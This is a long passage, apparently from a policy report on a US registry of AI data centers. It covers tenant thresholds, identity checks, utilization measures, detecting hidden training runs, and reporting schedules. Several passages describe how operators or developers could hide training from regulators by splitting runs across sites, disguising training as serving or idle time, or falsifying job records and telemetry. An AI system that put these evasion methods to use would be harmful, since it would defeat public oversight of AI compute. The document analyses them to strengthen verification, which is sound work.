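| **A**, a large AI developer with linked machines | 310,000 | 77.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **B**, a smaller AI developer with linked machines | 35,000 | 8.75% | No | Yes | Yes |
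| **C**, an online store with separate groups of 64 | 50,000 | 12.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| **D**, a start-up with linked machines | 5,000 | 1.25% | No | No | No |

The 10 percent test gives the worst result here. It covers the online store but misses Larkspur, which could train a large model. At a small site with 2,000 H100s, it would cover a tenant with only 200. A tenant's share also depends on how the registry defines the site's boundary. If the registry treated the Abilene campus and its 672-megawatt expansion as one site, OpenAI's share would fall from 100 to 55 percent when the expansion opened, even though OpenAI would have as many machines as before.

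The training test is closest to what an AI regulator cares about, but its result depends heavily on assumptions. At 8-bit precision, 16,250 H100s would be enough. If the limit were 30 days instead of 90, the tenant would need 97,500 at 16 bits, and Larkspur would no longer count. The 10^26 figure would also miss some leading models, as Anthropic's 2026 releases showed. The online store's result could also change if the operator added fast links between its groups.

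A fixed amount of computing power is the best of the three, because an official needs only the inventory and the contract to apply it. It also covers the online store, which is probably of no interest to registry officials, but this adds only one entry.

All three tests miss the start-up, and they would still miss it if it rented 5,000 H100s at each of seven sites run by different operators. It would then have as many accelerators as Larkspur, and no single operator would know. Heim and colleagues recommend standard reporting across cloud companies so that a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting its work among them. A registry could require a brief entry for every tenant with at least 1,000 accelerators at a site, add up the accelerators in each tenant's entries nationwide, and require a full entry once the total passed 10,000.

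The test also has to apply to every layer of the chain. If tenant A were a cloud company that divided its machines equally among 62 customers, it would pass all three tests, but none of its customers would pass any.

The November 2026 export rule on remote access already sets its threshold as an absolute amount, about 760 H100s. This is much lower because the rule covers only customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries. A registry could likewise set a lower threshold for tenants with a parent company in one of those countries.

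### Customer lists and identity checks

As of June 2026, some foreign data centers had to list their current and potential customers to become validated end users, which is the closest thing in American law to a tenant declaration. An applicant could presumably use the exception for legal prohibitions if its country's secrecy or data protection law forbade disclosure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization* gives no examples of the "exceptional circumstances" that also excuse an applicant, so an operator might claim them for a customer that wanted to stay anonymous. It also sets no minimum size for a customer and does not define a potential one. Read literally, the requirement would cover a student who rented one accelerator for an afternoon and every company that had asked for a price.

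The government could also attach conditions to an approval. WTTL's *Data Center Validated End User Program*, a trade-press summary of the October 2024 rule, mentions a limit on the computing power that a data center could supply to countries of concern and a ban on access by people working for those countries. To comply with either condition, an operator would have to know who its tenants were.

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out a broader plan, under which American cloud companies would verify the identity of their foreign customers. It carried out an order that President Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. The cloud companies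 would have kept the identity records themselves, so the government would not have received a general list of customers. The plan did not cover American customers, so for OpenAI's use of Abilene, Oracle would have had to establish only that OpenAI was American.

The Commerce Department never finalized the proposal, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists as proposed but not enacted. Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on training, but not for the identity checks, which were based on the 2021 order.

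At the start of 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not consider cloud services to be exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). BIS's November rule instead controls shipments of chips to overseas data centers that serve Chinese customers. The rule does not cover a site in Texas that rents accelerators to a Chinese company, because nobody exports the chips.

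The rule requires operators of sites abroad to know a good deal about their tenants. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve customers covered by the rule separate from the rest. Data centers that already served these customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores and social media companies, but an operator relying on that exemption has to know what its tenant is doing as well as who it is.

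Two bills in Congress would go further. One, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote use directly, issue licenses for it and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. It was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), and it will lapse in early January unless the Senate acts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill would let BIS write rules but would not itself create a list of tenants.

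The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A careful company might welcome this, but one that earned most of its revenue from a suspicious tenant would have a strong incentive not to report it.

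### Cloud companies as record keepers

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for using cloud companies to oversee AI developers. Governments mostly depend on what developers report about themselves, and developers have a growing incentive to hide unwelcome results. But developers need tens of thousands of accelerators, which few companies can supply. Those suppliers already record who their customers are and how much computing each one uses, because they need this information to bill them and keep the machines running. Governments could therefore have suppliers act like banks, which check customers' identities and keep records that investigators can use.

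The paper proposes that cloud companies protect models from theft, keep records, check customers' claims and cut off customers that break the rules. Record keeping is the easiest role, and the paper rates it "highly feasible" because companies already do it. According to the paper, identity checks on large customers should also be feasible if the companies are rigorous. The records would show policymakers who uses large amounts of computing, link each account to a real company, and help investigators find the developer responsible after an accident.

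Under this plan, the cloud company would usually keep the records. It would hand them over in response to a warrant or another legal demand, and would report unprompted only in special cases, such as a very large training run. A registry would also give the government a few facts about each large tenant in advance. Heim and colleagues also wanted to extend the 2024 identity checks to American customers with enough computing power to build leading models, which would have covered OpenAI.

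Two problems weaken the comparison with banks. A bank has many customers and can do without one, but a cloud company may have built an entire campus for a single developer. Oracle, for example, would be reporting on the customer that uses every building at Abilene. And some leading developers, such as Google, own their data centers, so no outside company would keep the records. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to those companies' internal use, but the government would then again be relying on the developer's own account.

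The assumption that training a large system requires chips in one place is also outdated. Developers can now train across sites, so one could spread a run over several cloud companies. Each company's separate records would not reveal the run, so a central list of large tenants is more useful now than it was in 2024.

### Objections to naming tenants

In comments submitted in April 2024, cloud companies raised most of the objections to the proposed identity checks. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal ignored the practical limits on what providers can learn about their customers. That objection is fair for small accounts and sales through resellers, but much weaker for large tenants. At $2 per accelerator per hour, renting 10,000 H100s costs about $175 million a year, and any sensible company would find out who will pay before signing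 a contract of that size.

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, warned that collecting and sharing customer information would create privacy risks and make American cloud companies less competitive. Foreign customers might prefer a provider that didn't report them. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's CSET, pointed out that malicious customers could also switch to foreign providers, over which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no authority. It recommended that BIS set a computing threshold for reports on large models and agree on common identity checks with allies. A registry of sites would at least treat American and foreign cloud companies in the United States alike, but it could still push some tenants abroad. The size of that effect is hard to judge, because someone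 who rents ten accelerators can move in an afternoon, while a developer that needs 50,000 may wait years for another site with enough power.

Data protection law is less of an obstacle than it appears. Heim and colleagues note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about individuals and places fewer limits on information about companies. Almost every tenant above 1,000 accelerators will be a company or a public body. The form could also ask for a department's contact details instead of an employee's name.

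Commercial secrecy is a better reason for caution. If a rival learned that a developer had reserved 100,000 accelerators from next March, it could guess when the developer's next model would arrive. Many cloud contracts also forbid the provider from naming the customer. A statute could override those clauses for filings to the registry, but someone could still steal the database.

Operators could reduce the damage from a leak by filing a code for each tenant instead of a name. The registry would give every large tenant a random code to use with all its providers, and keep the list that matches codes to names on a separate system. Officials could then add up one tenant's accelerators across twenty sites without knowing which company it was. The code has to be random because, if operators calculated it from the company's name, a thief could run the same calculation on the names of a few hundred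 AI companies and identify most of them. Even random codes would not hide the largest tenants, since anyone who saw a million H100s' worth of computing power in Abilene would know that the tenant was OpenAI.

Operators would prefer to keep tenants' names in their own records and reveal them only on request. This exposes the least information, and it works when officials already suspect a particular site. But unless operators also file codes for their tenants, officials could not tell that seven small tenants at seven sites were the same company.

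Government customers need separate treatment. An intelligence agency that rents accelerators will not want its name, or perhaps even the size of its contract, in a civilian database. Exempting whole sites, as the European energy rules do for defense, would not be enough, because a commercial site may have one classified tenant among ten ordinary ones. The operator could declare the site's full capacity and mark the agency's part "government", leaving the details to an official with a security clearance. If the operator left out the agency's machines, the tenants' shares would not add up to the site's total, and the gap would reveal roughly how much the agency was renting.

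Foreign governments may object even to an entry that gives only their country and a code. Heim and colleagues warn that this kind of oversight could affect American companies' ability to sell to public bodies abroad. A French ministry that rents machines in Virginia might accept such an entry, or it might rent in France instead.

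## Utilization

With an inventory and a list of tenants, officials would know how much computing a site could do and who could use it. They would also want to know how much computing it actually does, which operators call utilization. Operators use that word for at least four quantities, and a single cluster can be at 95 percent by one measure and 32 percent by another.

### Four measures of one cluster

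Suppose an operator runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days and customers rent 95,000 of them. Across the whole cluster, accelerators run programs 80 percent of the time on average. While running a program, an accelerator reaches 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed and its server draws 82 percent of its maximum power. An idle server draws perhaps 25 percent of its maximum.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Who has the figure |
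|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of capacity rented** | 95,000 ÷ 100,000 | 95% | The operator's sales staff |
| **Share of time busy** | Hours running a program ÷ all hours | 80% | Whoever runs the monitoring software |
| **Share of maximum power drawn** | 0.80 × 82% + 0.20 × 25% | 71% | The operator, from its meters |
| **Share of peak speed achieved** | 0.80 × 40% | 32% | Mostly the tenant |

Published figures suggest that these values are realistic, though the figures come from different machines. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports that useful training took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time, and that the H100s reached 38 to 43 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. When researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory trained models on a server with eight H100s, the server drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts, or 82 percent of its 10.2-kilowatt rating.

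The share of time a GPU is busy is the easiest measure to misread. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts a GPU as busy whenever it is running at least one routine, even if most of its circuits are idle. A GPU that spends an hour waiting for data from other GPUs can therefore be recorded as 100 percent busy.

### From utilization to computation

Only the share of peak speed tells officials how much computation a cluster has done:

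computation done = accelerators × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

For 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, that is

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The same cluster would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for training runs in the 2024 proposal, in about 29 days.

In the first example, the average over all 90 days was 32 percent, which gives 2.5 × 10^26. An official who used the rental figure of 95 percent in the formula would get 7.3 × 10^26, almost three times the correct figure.

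The operator also has to say which peak speed it used to calculate utilization. For an H100, 40 percent of the 16-bit peak is 20 percent of the 8-bit peak. If the operator filed 20 percent and an official multiplied it by the 16-bit peak, the official would count only half of the computation.

Accelerators often do the same arithmetic twice during training, because developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Hardware utilization counts all the operations a chip performs, while model utilization counts only those the model requires. Developers usually publish model utilization, but hardware utilization is easier for an outsider to measure. A registry could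 use either, as long as every operator used the same one.

### Three levels of reporting

An operator could report utilization as one figure for the whole site, as separate figures for training and for serving users, or as a record of each large job. The table shows all three for the cluster that averaged 32 percent.

| Level | Example | What officials could calculate | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
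| **One figure for the site** | 32 percent of peak | 2.5 × 10^26 operations in total | Whether the site trains models at all |
| **Training and serving** | 60 percent of operations for training | 1.5 × 10^26 operations of training | Whether this was one large run or hundreds of experiments |
| **Record of large jobs** | 60,000 accelerators, 40 days, 41 percent of peak | 8.4 × 10^25 operations in the largest run | One run listed as several |

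The site figure is easy to collect and useful for planning, but of little use to an AI regulator. The split between training and serving is more useful, though it depends on whether it is measured in accelerator-hours or operations. Chips often reach a lower share of their peak speed when serving users than when training, because they spend much of their time fetching data from memory while generating text. If a site divides its accelerator-hours equally between training at 45 percent of peak and serving at 15 percent, training accounts for half of the hours and three-quarters of the operations.

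Companies that publish how they use their computing report it in different units. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic divided its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 by cost, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. A batch of accelerators on an expensive short-term contract counts for more in that split than the same batch on a cheap long-term one. Anthropic also estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing from July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That week may not be typical, since one large training run can change the proportions.

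Two categories are also too few. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is the same operation as serving a user, so an operator could file most of the work under serving. This would matter because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the improvement in models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, although they had predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training.

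Dean and Larsen avoid this problem by separating a company's internal use of its models from its service to customers, so answers generated to train a better model count as capabilities research. Their log also records who started each job, the type of accelerator, the time window and the data. In their invented example, a company spends 64 percent of its accelerator-hours on capabilities research and 19 percent on serving customers.

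An operator that rents out whole servers could not fill in such a log, so its tenants would have to file the split and the job records.

### Low-detail and high-detail registries

Scher and Thiergart describe two kinds of record that a data center could keep of its chip use. The low-detail registry lists each workload with its type, model, project and size, and ideally accounts for all of the chips' time. It is like the record of large jobs but also covers small ones. They conclude that it "does not provide strong guarantees". An operator could probably falsify both the registry and the power or network readings that officials might compare it with, or split one workload so that it looked like several.

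The high-detail registry holds training transcripts. Each contains saved copies of the model's weights from different points in the run, along with the data, settings and random numbers needed to repeat it. An inspector could rerun a few short segments and check whether they produced the declared weights. Transcripts also make it harder to declare the second half of a large run as a new one, because its transcript would begin with trained weights instead of random ones.

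Scher and Thiergart think operators could start keeping either registry within a year. Checking transcripts would take longer because it requires a data center that both sides trust not to leak the code. They expect reruns to take one to five years to develop.

The paper's assessment of the low-detail registry assumes that the cheater is a government with a large budget. The same registry should work better domestically, because a company that files false job records with an American agency risks prosecution and has employees who might report it. The paper leaves the analysis of domestic rules and weaker adversaries to future work.

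An operator can hide work behind plausible records if officials don't know what utilization to expect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes checking that declared jobs add up to the total computing implied by power meters. It lists estimating the best achievable utilization for a given job and cluster as an unsolved problem. Suppose a tenant with 100,000 H100s declares a 90-day job at 30 percent of peak when the hardware could have reached 45 percent. The missing 15 points amount to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is enough for a second run above the 2024 threshold but could also be the result of bad software.

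### Telling training from other work

Researchers have tried to identify what accelerators are doing from physical measurements, without reading any code. In the most precise of these experiments, described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) placed a coil that senses changes in current on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, at ten million readings per second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, serving and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training was especially easy to recognize when the chip was updating the model's weights.

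They then posed as a dishonest operator and recorded another 680 traces, using four methods to make training look like serving. The 97 percent figure applies only to the first set, in which nobody was hiding anything.

That accuracy can also produce more false alarms than correct detections across a whole site. Suppose officials measure 1,000 groups of accelerators, of which 10 are secretly training. If the software misclassifies 3 percent of each kind, it flags about 30 groups that are not training, along with the 10 that are. Repeated measurements would remove some false alarms, but not those caused by an unusual program that always looks like training.

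An operator could instead supply readings that the chips already produce. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests this approach on 152 workloads, including 93 training jobs, 59 of which were disguised as serving or as something other than AI. It compares the approach with WAVE, an earlier method that identifies serving with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but adds an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent. A one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours with WAVE, so no operator could leave WAVE running. The chips' existing readings avoid this slowdown, but they come from software on the operator's own machines, and a dishonest operator could alter them.

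A power meter outside the building would be harder to tamper with. During training, thousands of accelerators compute together and then wait for one another, so the site's power draw can rise and fall in a steady rhythm. During Meta's Llama 3 run, the swings reached tens of megawatts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it slowly drifts, even with smaller jobs running in the background. The paper also estimates what it would cost an operator to hide the rhythm and considers other equipment that could imitate it. But its power traces come from a mathematical model, so the detector still needs a trial on a real site. Batteries that smooth the swings to protect the grid would presumably weaken the signal too.

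Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could be enough to catch an operator determined to cheat, who might disguise training by running it 20 percent slower. They suggest having an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power use, and afterwards checking only that the power use still matches. The inspector would have to return whenever the operator made major changes to its software.

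Network links may be a more reliable indicator of how a cluster is used, because conventional training needs fast links between groups of accelerators and serving doesn't. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128 and limit the links between them to a speed that is fast enough to serve text but too slow for training. This would be harder to fake than a power trace, though methods such as DiLoCo, which exchange updates less often, are reducing training's need for fast links. The limit would also hamper lawful services that handle images or video, so it is better suited to sites that have promised not to train models than to those that have only filed a declaration.

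### Why outside estimates can be wrong

Declarations could give a regulator more accurate figures than the estimates outsiders already make of how much computing AI companies use. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the computing used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high.

The next day Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates, revised one on the forum LessWrong, in a reply collected in backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter (a weight the model uses to process a given piece of text) and each token, a word or part of a word in the training data. Nesov had assumed that one generation of Claude Opus had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

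6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Nesov lowered the estimate by three-quarters. The earlier estimate had inferred the model's size partly from the cost of serving it, which required assuming a utilization rate. Nesov lowered that rate from 60 or 70 percent to about 40, and assumed training at 16 bits instead of 8. These numbers are all guesses, but Anthropic could look up the actual figures.

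The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cover the computing each developer uses, which can differ greatly from what its parent company owns. Google, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic, so Google's own researchers can't use that capacity. Even a perfect count of a developer's accelerators wouldn't show the size of its training runs. Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on research, yet most of its 2026 models fell below the 2024 training threshold.

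Utilization also affects which jobs a registry should record. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company has recommended a training threshold of 10^25 operations since June. At 40 percent of peak, 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold in just under three days, and 10,000 would reach it in 29 days. A registry that recorded only jobs lasting a month or more would miss many runs that reach the threshold.

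### Idle capacity

Officials would have reason to collect utilization data even if they had no interest in what the machines compute. Idle accelerators tie up grid connections that other customers want, and their owner can put them to work much faster than it can build a new site.

China had the best-known glut of computing capacity. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built capacity was unused. Local governments and investors had rushed to build data centers, often far from potential customers. That July, Reuters reported utilization of about 20 to 30 percent at many of the new centers. Both figures are more than a year old, and demand for AI has grown a great deal since. Such reports also tend not to specify the kind of utilization, so a low figure could mean that a building is unrented or that its tenant has little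 work to do.

The American evidence is more anecdotal and mostly concerns a shortage of electricity rather than customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in storage that it couldn't plug in. Bloomberg reported that month that two new data centers in Santa Clara, California, could stand empty for years because the city's utility wasn't ready to supply them. Neither example shows how common the problem is, and no national count exists.

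*Amendment to H.R. 3628, as Reported* (Lieu, 2025) would require the energy secretary to list every American data center that a company had built or expanded in the previous five years and that was out of operation or running at less than 25 percent utilization. The secretary would also explain why each group of sites was idle and estimate the power demand of keeping them connected to the grid. The proposal does not define utilization. A cluster that is busy half of the time and reaches 40 percent of peak performance while busy has a utilization of 50 percent if measured by time in use, but 20 percent if measured by average share of peak performance. Whether the site is listed could therefore depend on the measure used.

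Operators could also hide work by declaring it as idle time. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started up as idle, which adds up to 7 percent of their example company's computing. For a company with a million H100s, that is 70,000 accelerators, which could perform 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 percent of peak. Power readings would help detect this, since a truly idle accelerator draws only a fraction of its maximum power.

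### Commercial secrecy

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, with some justification. The share of peak speed a developer achieves shows how good its engineers are, and its job records or rental contracts could reveal its release plans. Operators have a different reason for secrecy, since a cloud company with a third of its machines unrented would not want its lenders or customers to find out.

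Still, companies have voluntarily released much of this information. Meta published its share of peak speed for Llama 3. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's training compute had a competitive downside, but said the subject had become too important to keep secret, according to IT之家. Reporting to a registry would reveal less, because the figures would go to officials and not to competitors. Operators could report the size of each job within a range, such as 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 operations, after the job had finished. A regulator that wanted to act during a run would need the record sooner, which would strengthen the objection about competition.

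Training transcripts have the strongest case for secrecy because they contain the model itself. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures governments might guard such information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. A domestic registry has no good reason to hold the transcripts. The developer could keep them on its own machines and file only a cryptographic hash of each, as with lists of serial numbers.

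## Update schedules and events that trigger notification

Most items in a declaration describe a site on a single date, but operators add accelerators, sign up tenants and connect new power supplies all year. A registry would therefore need a schedule of regular reports and a list of trigger events, which are changes an operator must report without waiting for the next scheduled report.

### From land purchase to closure

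The first filings for a site would consist mostly of plans, which the operator would replace with measurements once the machines were running.

| Stage | What the company would file | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Land bought or leased** | Parcel, buyer, planned power | GRID Act (proposed) |
| **Construction** | Building map, contracted power, expected accelerators, opening date | S. 4213 and S. 5054 (proposed) |
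| **First power** | Energized capacity, inventory and network of the first hall, tenants | None that covers accelerators |
| **Expansion** | Every item that changes | S. 4213 (proposed) |
| **Sale** | New owner and operator | Validated end-user rule on material changes, for sites abroad |
| **Closure** | Closing date, destination of each batch of accelerators | None |

Rules that require notice before a data center opens must identify who files, because the site does not yet have an operator. Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, S. 5054, would require the "data center operator" to make a first disclosure 180 days before opening. It defines that operator as a person that operates a data center, and read literally, nobody fits that definition six months before the opening. The GRID Act (*Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act*, U.S. Senate, 2026) has a better definition, which covers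 companies that plan to own, operate or maintain a data center within five years. It would also require the company and its utility each to publish their power agreement, so officials could compare the two versions. Dick Durbin's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4213, would require a report from anyone "seeking to construct" or expand a large site but gives no deadline.

When a site changes hands, the seller and the buyer should both file with the registry, and the site and its halls should keep their identifiers. Otherwise officials might see one site close and another open at the same address, with no sign that the machines were the same.

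Closing a cluster should trigger a notification because it can put 50,000 used accelerators on the market within weeks. The final inventory should be zero, so the units sold, moved and scrapped have to add up to the last declared stock.

### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the computing power of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and early 2025. If a site grew at that rate,

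true capacity ÷ reported capacity = 2^(months since the report ÷ 9)

The number of accelerators in the leading systems grew more slowly, by a factor of 1.6 a year, and the systems' power needs doubled each year. The table shows how far each figure could exceed the last reported value.

| Time since the report | Accelerators | Power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 12% | 19% | 26% |
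| **6 months** | 26% | 41% | 59% |
| **12 months** | 60% | 100% | 152% |

The declared figure for computing power goes out of date fastest because operators install better accelerators as well as more of them. If operators had to update their declarations only when the number of accelerators rose, they could replace old machines with the same number of faster ones without reporting the change.

The pace seems to have held since then. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed. Epoch AI estimates the Abilene campus at the equivalent of about 1,019,000 H100s in November 2026. That is a fivefold increase in 20 months, or a doubling every eight and a half months. Two sites are weak evidence for a trend, but Abilene may not be the largest, in which case the leading systems have grown faster than this.

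Pilz and colleagues calculated these rates from 57 systems that were each among the world's ten most powerful when they opened, so the rates mostly measure how much bigger each new record-holder was than the last, not how any one site grows. An existing site is more likely to stay the same size for months and then jump. Abilene's capacity rose by a third in about two months in the fall of 2026, when its last two buildings came into service. With annual reporting, a jump like this could go unreported for most of a year. Quarterly reporting would shorten that delay, but a site that had finished growing would have nothing new to report each quarter.

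### The calendar in the 2024 proposal

In 2024, BIS proposed a reporting schedule for domestic clusters, but it never finalized the proposal. According to the Federal Register notice, companies would have notified BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, with each notification covering plans for the following six months. BIS would therefore have learned of a planned cluster between three and six months in advance. A company expecting a cluster on December 1 would have reported it on July 15 and again on October 15.

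The look-ahead works well for construction, which takes a long time to plan, and less well for sales. A company that decided on October 20 to buy a finished cluster and took it over on November 10 would not have had to file anything until January 15.

After each notice, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. If a filing was incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 each time BIS found the new version incomplete. It had seven days to answer any follow-up questions, with the option of asking for more time. BIS set no deadline for itself. Suppose it took a week at each step:

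- The company files its notice on April 15, and BIS sends questions on April 22.
- The company answers on May 22, and on May 29 BIS tells it that the answers are incomplete.
- The company resubmits them on June 12, and BIS asks for clarification on June 19.
- The company replies on June 26.

BIS would have had all the answers ten weeks after the notice, 19 days before the next notice in July. If BIS had taken three weeks at each step, the answers would have arrived after the July notice.

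A company with no new activity would have had to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop filing until it had something to report. These nil returns let officials distinguish an operator with no news from one that forgot to file. But the proposal covered only acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, so an operator could have sent seven nil returns and then dismantled its cluster without reporting it.

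### How other reporting rules compare

The delay includes both the interval between reports and the time operators need to prepare each one. The next table adds the two together and shows how old the newest figures could be just before the next report arrived, and how much a site's computing power could have grown by then if it doubled every nine months.

| Rule | Regular report | Oldest the figures could be | Possible growth | Status |
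|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 BIS proposal** | Quarterly, 15 days after the quarter | 3.5 months | 31% | Never finalized |
| **Validated end users** | Twice a year, 15 days after each half | 6.5 months | 65% | In the October 2024 rule; November 2026 changes may affect it |
| **European Union** | By May 15, for the previous year | 16.5 months | 256% | In force |
| **S. 5054** | By December 31, for the previous year | 24 months | 535% | Proposed |

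The last two rules collect electricity figures, which would rise more slowly. Even so, if power doubled every year, S. 5054's newest figures could be only a quarter of the true ones.

Warner's bill creates a long delay by giving operators a full year to report on the previous year. The operator of a data center opening on January 1, 2028, would have to file estimates for its first year by July 5, 2027. The first report with measured figures would cover 2028 and would not be due until December 31, 2029. For almost two and a half years, officials might have only the estimates, and the bill doesn't require the operator to revise them if the plan changes. Moving the deadline to March 31 would cut nine months from the delay, and operators could easily meet it because they are billed for power every month.

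### Trigger events

The table lists possible trigger events. Its last column shows which parts come from a rule or bill and which are only illustrations.

| Item | Event | Threshold | Deadline | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Land bought or leased for a site | 20 MW planned | 30 days | Event and threshold from the GRID Act (proposed); deadline illustrative |
| **Ownership** | Change of control or a new large owner | 25 percent | 30 days | Corporate Transparency Act and its rules, in force only for companies formed abroad |
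| **Chips** | Computing power added | Equivalent of 10,000 H100s | 30 days | Illustration |
| **Chips** | Accelerators missing or stolen | 64 | 3 days | Illustration |
| **Network** | New link to another site | 100 Gbit/s | Before first use | Speed from the 2023 order (revoked); rest illustrative |
| **Power** | New grid contract or generators | 25 MW | 30 days | Threshold from S. 4213 and S. 5054 (proposed), which apply it to whole sites; rest illustrative |
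| **Tenants** | New major tenant | 10,000 H100s | 30 days | Illustration |
| **Tenants** | New tenant with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country | About 760 H100s | Before access begins | Threshold from the November 2026 export rule, in force for sites abroad; rest illustrative |
| **Utilization** | Large training run planned | 10^26 operations | Next quarterly notice | 2024 proposal (never finalized) |
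| **Any item** | "Material or substantive change" | Not defined | "Promptly" | Validated end-user rule, for sites abroad |

The last row comes from the October 2024 rule in the Federal Register, which treats everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact. The duty to report changes applies even while the application is pending. The rule's wording covers unlisted events, but an operator has to guess whether a new tenant is "material" and whether reporting within a month is "prompt". A domestic rule could keep that wording for unlisted events and set numerical thresholds and deadlines for the common cases.

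As with tenants, a percentage would be a poor threshold for added computing power, because an increase of just under 10 percent at a campus the size of Abilene could be 100,000 H100s. The count of added accelerators should also run from the last report. If it restarted with each delivery, an operator could keep adding 9,000 at a time without ever having to file.

If operators had to report ownership changes within thirty days after a sale, companies could keep their negotiations secret, but the government would learn about the buyer too late to block the sale. It could still order the buyer to sell, as it did with MineOne, but only after the buyer had taken over the site. A registry could limit the advance notice requirement to buyers with a parent company in an arms-embargoed country.

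### Stale data and excessive filing

Suppose an operator installs 2,000 H100s a week for 50 weeks. If it had to report every delivery, it would file 50 times, and the registry would never be more than 2,000 accelerators behind. If it had to report only after adding 10,000, and filed immediately, it would file ten times and the gap would never exceed 10,000. If it had 30 days to file and always waited until the last day, it would file about five times, and the gap could reach 19,000. If it reported quarterly, 15 days after each quarter ended, it would file four times, and the gap could reach about 30,000.

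The trigger works better than the quarterly report. It gives officials more current figures, though operators must file a few more reports while the site is growing, and it requires no filings once growth stops. Regular reports would still be necessary to catch small changes that never reach a threshold, but they could come twice a year.

Too many filings would also burden the registry. If 200 sites each reported 50 deliveries a year, its staff would receive 10,000 notices, nearly all of them routine. An important one, such as a new link between two large sites, could sit unread for weeks.

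Operators could avoid most of this paperwork by sending some data automatically. A program could send the registry the monitoring software's daily count of each accelerator model and alert officials only when the total crossed a threshold. Operators would still have to report a sale of the company, a new lease or uninstalled accelerators by hand, because the program could not report them.

An automatic feed also creates problems. A failed switch can make 5,000 accelerators disappear from the count for an afternoon, so the program should wait several days before raising an alert. Readings every few minutes would reveal when a developer started and stopped a training run, which a daily count of installed machines would not. Security staff would dislike a permanent connection between their cluster and a government server. The operator could reduce the security risk by sending the file from a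 separate computer through a one-way link, which lets data out but not in. For a first version of the registry, a monthly file uploaded by an employee would provide most of the benefit.

### Correcting honest errors

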